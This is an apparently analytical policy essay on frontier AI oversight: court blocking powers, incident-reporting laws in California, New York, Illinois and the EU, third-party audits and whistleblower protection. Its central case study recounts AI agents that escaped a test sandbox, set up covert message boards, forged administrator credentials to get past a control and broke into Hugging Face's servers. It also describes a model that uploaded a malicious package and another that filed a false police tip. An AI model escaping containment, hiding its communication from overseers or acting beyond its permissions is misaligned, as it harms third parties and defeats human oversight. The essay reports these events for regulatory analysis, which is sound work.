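One alternative is to let companies launch models without permission but give a court the power to stop them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* that in October 2026 Anthropic told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. This would be a significant new power, because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties when a company breaks its duties.

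ARI's federal version would let senior officials named in the law order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That would be hard to show for a model nobody has used yet, so the power would be better suited to emergencies than to stopping a release that might be unsafe.

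ARI's second rule, for doubtful launches, comes closer to licensing. Companies' frameworks would have to state the conditions for stopping, and if there was a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment should halt until someone resolved it. An examiner who doubted a filter could then delay a launch without going to court, possibly for months, unless the law also set a deadline for resolving such disputes.

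## What must a company report when its AI causes an incident?

Tests don't catch every problem, so officials also want to know what goes wrong in practice. A developer knows far more about its models than any government does, and it may not want to publicise a failure. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that compulsory reports can narrow this gap in knowledge, and that real incidents can help settle disputes over which dangers are serious.

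In aviation, some of the most useful reports concern accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The US government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

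Data-breach laws show the value of a simple trigger for reporting. A business must notify Californians if an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name with a social security number. It does not first have to work out whether that person has used the data. Congress was less specific in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

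### What the state laws require

A frontier developer in California must report a *critical safety incident*, which SB 53 defines as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
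- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. Only its clause on deception applies before anyone is harmed. If a company discovered that foreign spies had copied its best model, none of the three laws would require an incident report until someone was hurt.

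Earlier proposals had broader reporting requirements. According to a report cited in ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, the previous year's California bill would have made companies report all incidents. The article adds that New York was then planning to require companies to report potential risks of serious harm before an incident happened.

A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The Illinois General Assembly also chose 72 hours. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, so a company might argue that they don't start until it has finished investigating whether the event qualifies. New York leaves little room for this argument because its 72 hours can also start when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's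 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California and New York both require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Companies send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state emergency management agency in Illinois. A report in California or New York has to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company that learns more later may amend its California report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, though California's office has to review only the companies' reports.

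The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request in California or New York. The California Legislature reasoned that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government and must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A useful anonymous summary may be hard to produce because there are so few companies at the frontier. If only one company reports an incident in a year, the summary will either make that company easy to identify or contain little information.

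### The European deadlines

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Code also allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not the public.

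The EU definition covers much more than the American one. One serious injury can be enough to require a report, and the theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone gets hurt. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, so a company could dispute whether the reporting duty covers a prototype it never meant to sell.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

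In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and ran them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Information about the 27 June alert comes from the company's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

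- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself) leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service. Others find it and start using the service as a message board.
- **Late May:** Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and the messages.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the message board to move through the network. They decide that the test can continue.
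- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' activity knocks out the service. Security staff rebuild it, which wipes the messages, and the hacking tests resume. The agents set up a new message board and get back online.
- **10 to 12 July:** Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials, break into the company's production systems and spread through them.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion by an AI agent system.
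- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity on its own network, and the company starts stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its models to the attack on Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face detected the intruder first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By the time it published the disclosure, the company had removed the intruder, reported the attack to law enforcement and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still did not know which model had carried out the attack.

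In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI learned of the link to Hugging Face by talking to Hugging Face. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

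Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. California later sued OpenAI, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

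OpenAI openly admitted some of its failures. The leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of what their colleagues saw in May. The company already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

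### Did California's law require a report?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. It gives two reasons, neither of them quite right: the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Three of the definitions don't cover the incident because it did too little harm. The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. The catastrophic-risk clause comes closer to applying, because this was a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the law's threshold.

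The clause on deception requires no injury. Its exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against a set target. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably does not apply. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to get round controls, but it presumably did not mean OpenAI's own controls. The exception also cannot cover what the agents did in May, because they were being trained then, not evaluated.

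It is less clear that the agents used "deceptive techniques". In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have tried everything available, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden their efforts. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had got past a control by forging administrator credentials for an internal service. That is deception in the ordinary sense, which strengthens the case for a report, but OpenAI could answer that fooling a computer is different from deceiving the company.

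The incident must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest requirement to meet, since most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat and the damage here was limited. But OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Those statements would make it harder for the company to argue in court that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

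So KQED was too definite. The argument that OpenAI had to report is respectable, and stronger now than in July, but a careful lawyer could still have advised the company that it didn't. The legislature's instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally favours a report. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers the question unclear. Even if the law did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August, 15 days after it made the connection, to send a confidential report with four pieces of information, and it told the public more than that on 21 July.

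The break-in fits the European categories better, as a serious cybersecurity breach, unless the research exemption applies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed the break-in as an incident because a malfunction had led directly to a cyberattack that compromised another company's infrastructure, which was enough without any injury.

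### What companies disclosed by choice

Because OpenAI had no clear duty to report the incident, it decided what to disclose and when. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's first statement, the company was promising a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, and it was far more detailed than SB 53 could have required. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

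OpenAI handled another case very differently, confirming it only after Reuters had reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and its leaders had reportedly known for weeks. OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, and Hugging Face as a security incident. It added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web thought this was partly fair, because the wiki case does not clearly fit the categories of the EU Code that OpenAI had signed.

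Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September. The California Attorney General alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those cases were probably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders cannot tell because, according to the state, OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them.

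In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reported. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. SB 53 would not have required a report of such a case unless the model had deceived its developer, because the other clauses apply only if there is death, injury or catastrophic harm.

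In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It described the effects as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not detect and report the incident until weeks later.

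A shorter legal deadline would not have fixed that delay if Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of it. Reporting deadlines are counted from when a company discovers an incident, so they put the least pressure on companies that monitor their models badly. The law therefore needs to require monitoring as well as reporting, as OpenAI proposed to California in August.

### Should companies report near misses?

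In late May, OpenAI's staff saw that a frontier model had accessed the internet without authorisation. If California had required companies to report any such access within 15 days, a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if a state official had not known what to do with the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and decide whether it was serious. The people who dealt with the July outage might then have known about it.

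Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report theft of model weights and loss of control even when no harm follows. More generally, they want companies to report events that would change how the government or the public understands the risk, for example because the event was unexpected or revealed a security failure. The aim is sensible, but this would work poorly as a legal requirement because companies would have to judge how surprised other people would be. It would work better as a guide for an agency that writes and revises a list of specific events to report, a power Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have.

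The main practical objection is that companies would have too many events to report. Models often try to get round restrictions, and METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and an agent tried a blocked connection in one of every 10,000, the company would have 100 events to report daily. California's emergency office would need a lot of staff to find the important ones, and a company could hide a serious event among trivial ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

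Most of these events do not need their own report. A company could report promptly when a model reaches someone else's system or somebody steals its weights, and give only totals and notable examples for attempts that its controls stopped. The totals could go into the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers already send to California every three months. For serious events, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a short notice first and a full account later, so that engineers don't have to fill in forms while they are still trying to contain the models.

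Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but gives no protection from penalties or lawsuits, and OpenAI's experience will not reassure them. But copying aviation's leniency would go too far, because a developer that skimps on security saves money and time, while a pilot gains nothing from misreading a chart. The developer should not get immunity just by filing a report. The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents offers a compromise. Nobody can use the report itself as evidence in court, but the underlying facts remain open to investigation. A similar rule for AI would give companies less reason to keep quiet, and victims could still sue.

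Security can justify delaying publication, but it is a weak reason not to report at all. An early report on the Hugging Face attack could have described software flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so it made sense to tell the software's makers before the public. California could likewise wait until the flaws were fixed and then publish an account. It currently has to publish only a yearly summary, so other developers might never learn from a rival's mistake, just as TWA's pilots did not.

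Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, The Next Web reported. OpenAI made its own request to California 18 days later. That request defines an incident so narrowly that it probably leaves out both the wiki and the false police tip. OpenAI uses a wider test to decide whom to notify. According to Duball, the company also notified organisations whose websites or services its models had harmed in other ways. A law could start from that test, since OpenAI has already applied it in 100 cases.

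According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake and supports amending the law. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents and lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The legislature can take up the bill in January 2027.

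The lower threshold would not have made OpenAI report the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was injured. The clause on loss of control would require such a report, and it could pass without the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold would have much wider effects, because SB 53 also uses "catastrophic risk" to determine what a safety framework has to cover. A large developer would have to plan for accidents that might seriously injure a single person, as well as for disasters.

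## Who checks whether a company does what it says?

A large developer writes its own safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports. Neither California nor New York requires it to hire an outsider to check them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois will require this from 2028. Some companies have already chosen to have outside reviews, and their experience gives some idea of what a compulsory audit might find.

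### Testing a model, auditing a company and judging the risk

People use the word "audit" loosely, and a company can pass one kind of check while failing another.

An *evaluation* measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks before its release. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve. METR could not determine the upper limit of the model's abilities with these tasks, but it judged from the wider evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. These results do not show whether Anthropic was keeping the promises in its safety framework.

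A *compliance audit* compares a company's conduct with a rule or a promise. If the company promised in its framework that outsiders would test whether its model can help with biological weapons, the auditor asks who ran the test, when, and whether managers saw the results before the launch. The auditor doesn't need to judge whether the test was good.

Somebody also has to judge whether the *remaining risk* is acceptable. This takes both evidence about the model and its safeguards and a decision about how much danger other people should have to bear. Two reviewers could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe this year and still disagree about whether the company should release it.

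Illinois requires only the compliance audit. A company whose framework promises very little could pass it every year with a dangerous model.

### What Illinois will require

A company must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly did not set a deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

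The company chooses the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result.

The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares must count, but it is less clear whether a firm could audit a developer that also pays it for consulting. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley mentions as a precedent, is stricter about the auditors of very large online platforms. In the year before the audit, they must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and they can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

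The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Some of these limits are sensible, because the contents would be valuable to a rival or a foreign spy. But an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The act also refers only to materials, so an auditor may have to argue for permission to interview engineers or run the model.

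Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the act, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also refer to "the Act's obligations". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks, which fits the text better. That section also contains the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. But the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state and the protection for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor could check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but would not have to check whether it reported incidents to the state.

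The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", another term the act doesn't define. Suppose a company kept 49 of the 50 promises in its framework, but the one it broke was to have outsiders test whether its most capable model could help with biological weapons. The auditor could find 98% compliance or a serious failure, depending on whether they count the promises or weigh their importance. The act reduces this problem by requiring the auditor to describe and explain every material deviation and recommend improvements, so a careful reader could still find the missing test even if the report's overall conclusion was favourable.

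The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. This may be the most useful part. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage had not understood what their colleagues saw in May, and an auditor who asked how staff passed on warnings might have noticed this. The rest of the report covers who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

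Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state emergency management agency. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, since the act exempts those in the state's possession from public-records requests. The company must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

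A company that skips the audit faces the act's usual civil penalties. A bad report itself brings no penalty, but the Attorney General can sue over the breaches it describes. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. If a company's lawyers commissioned the trial, the company might be able to keep the findings secret and fix the problems before the official auditor arrived. Fixing problems early would be good for safety, but the public would never learn what had been wrong.

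### What outside reviewers have found so far

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, and it has let METR review several of them. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's claim that its models automating research posed very little risk, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026).

METR's October review covered the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

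Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This should worry anyone who expects the models to become more capable, since the main reason for reassurance will then disappear. A compliance audit could have missed these problems, because Anthropic might have followed its framework perfectly and still made a weak argument.

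Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Casper, Ezell and colleagues had argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need much more than the ability to send a model questions. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's inner workings, such as its weights, and to information about how the company built and tested it.

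Outside review can help even before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when the company then had to assemble transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

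On 15 October Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

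Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can redact even on narrow grounds. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows.

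Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

One comparison between the public and private editions of a company's report has been published. The public edition of Anthropic's August report said AI was speeding up the company's work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private edition gave a best estimate only slightly under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate, so it would be hard to call false, but it hid how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company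 was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI made similar arrangements in mid-November and described them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each assessor agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI, so a problem outside all four scopes could go unexamined.

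Critics doubt that evaluators who work at a company's invitation can act as inspectors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given the organisation. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI laboratories. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

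Two of METR's published reviews found Anthropic's reports inadequate, which counts against the charge of friendliness. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end the arrangement if it grew tired of such findings, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois would not require it to let METR back in. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers soften their wording to avoid losing access.

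Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing and publishing evidence. Her reason is that an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If investigators published their evidence, other scientists could check their reasoning, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly investigator.

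Illinois's act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but hardly at all for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point with four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Illinois doesn't specify a level, so two auditors could both report substantial compliance even if one had investigated far less thoroughly than the other.

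### How Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts.

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, including consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a partner whose job was to advise on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the Enron work.

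The accounting rules also encouraged box-ticking. Enron could leave a partnership's debts off its own balance sheet if, among other things, an outside investor had put in equity worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Enron designed partnerships to meet the 3% test, and its auditor, Andersen, could approve each one without asking whether the accounts as a whole gave an honest picture. In at least one partnership the outside investment was below 3%, and Andersen later told Congress that Enron had withheld the relevant documents.

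Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, which managers had often done before. The partner leading the audit must change every five years. A new public board inspects accounting firms, which had previously reviewed one another. Deloitte had passed Andersen in a review published a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

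These remedies have not made audits reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed, and the figure was still 39% a year later. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. But auditors of frontier AI will lack the detailed standards and decades of practice that financial auditors have.

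Congress did not change who pays auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such a change in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The plants had to have their pollution audited each year, and normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

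The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Smokestack emissions are also much easier to measure than a safety culture. Still, it is better evidence than most debates about auditing have, and it suggests that Illinois has fixed only part of the problem. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the crudest kind of pressure, but the company still chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to please it. Illinois already charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the act. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

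Illinois also has no general ban on auditors consulting for the companies they audit. This could soon matter for Accenture, one of Anthropic's voluntary evaluators, which has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help Accenture's clients use Anthropic's models. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially, and Accenture is large enough that it may not. But if Accenture wanted to become Anthropic's official auditor in Illinois, somebody would have to decide whether the partnership was a financial interest.

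Random assignment works only if there are several good auditors to assign. Few people may understand frontier models, and many of those who do work for the developers, used to, or might want to. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could disqualify most of the people able to do the job, while a loose one would allow the kind of auditors Gyges objects to.

### Should the government do the checking?

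The main arrangements differ in who picks the checker and who can get rid of it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who can end the relationship | What the public can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company | The company | The evaluators' findings, after redactions |
| Illinois auditor | The company | The company, but it must hire another | A summary and a redacted report |
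| Resident bank examiner | The government | The government | Very little |
| Licensed verification organisation | The company, from those with a licence | The company, or the government by withdrawing the licence | Depends on the law |

Government inspectors don't depend on a company's goodwill or repeat business, but it is hard to find enough of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, partly because it lacks the staff. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, investigators found that Boeing had not fully informed the agency about the flight-control software involved. In 2020 Congress tightened the agency's control over company employees who do certification work, but did not abolish the system. A government that wanted to inspect AI companies would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying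 employers in the world.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both work alongside a company's staff and can see problems as they develop, without waiting for a yearly report. But a bank cannot send its examiners away, and it has to answer their questions. Even these powers are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but were too slow to force the bank to fix them.

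Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, large frontier developers would be audited by private *independent verification organisations*, which they would hire and the federal government would license and oversee, DLA Piper explains. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system would work there. If Congress passed the bill, Illinois might let companies follow the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal audits were at least as rigorous, Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

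Hadfield has a more ambitious version, called *regulatory markets*, which she first set out in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and licensed private regulators would compete to invent ways of achieving them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients' results were bad. Hadfield argues that governments cannot invent good methods fast enough on their own, and that a market would draw private money and talent into the work. A licensed firm could match the salaries at an AI laboratory, which a government agency usually can't.

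But the companies would still be the customers, so a developer could look for the most lenient licensed firm. It would have more reason to do so if certification also protected it from lawsuits, as some proposals would allow. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. The government is supposed to prevent such leniency by watching results. That could work for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because a bad regulator's clients would soon have a worse record. It would not work for a catastrophe that might happen once in decades, because careless and careful regulators would have equally clean records until it happened.

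For rare disasters, the licensing agency would itself have to check the work, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could rerun a random sample of each organisation's tests, interview some of the same engineers, and withdraw its licence if the findings proved unreliable. This would take far fewer public experts than inspecting every company from scratch, but they would need to be as good as the people they were checking.

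## How does the law protect employees who report dangers?

An outside auditor has to know what to ask for, but employees may come across a problem while doing their jobs. In late May 2026, for example, only OpenAI's staff could have known that its agents had reached the internet without permission. If managers wrongly decide that such an event doesn't matter, the company won't report it, and officials will probably hear about it only if an employee tells them.

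An employee who reports a danger may lose their job, because in most of the United States an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that the law does not forbid. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal whistleblower laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and that most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. If an engineer in 2024 had believed her company was about to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon, the company might have been free to dismiss her for warning the government, because the release would probably have broken no law.

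Companies could also use financial pressure to keep employees quiet. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared did not yet involve illegal conduct.

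### What California protects

SB 53 bars every frontier developer, large or not, from punishing a "covered employee" for a protected report. Developers also may not make or enforce a policy or contract that prevents such a report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

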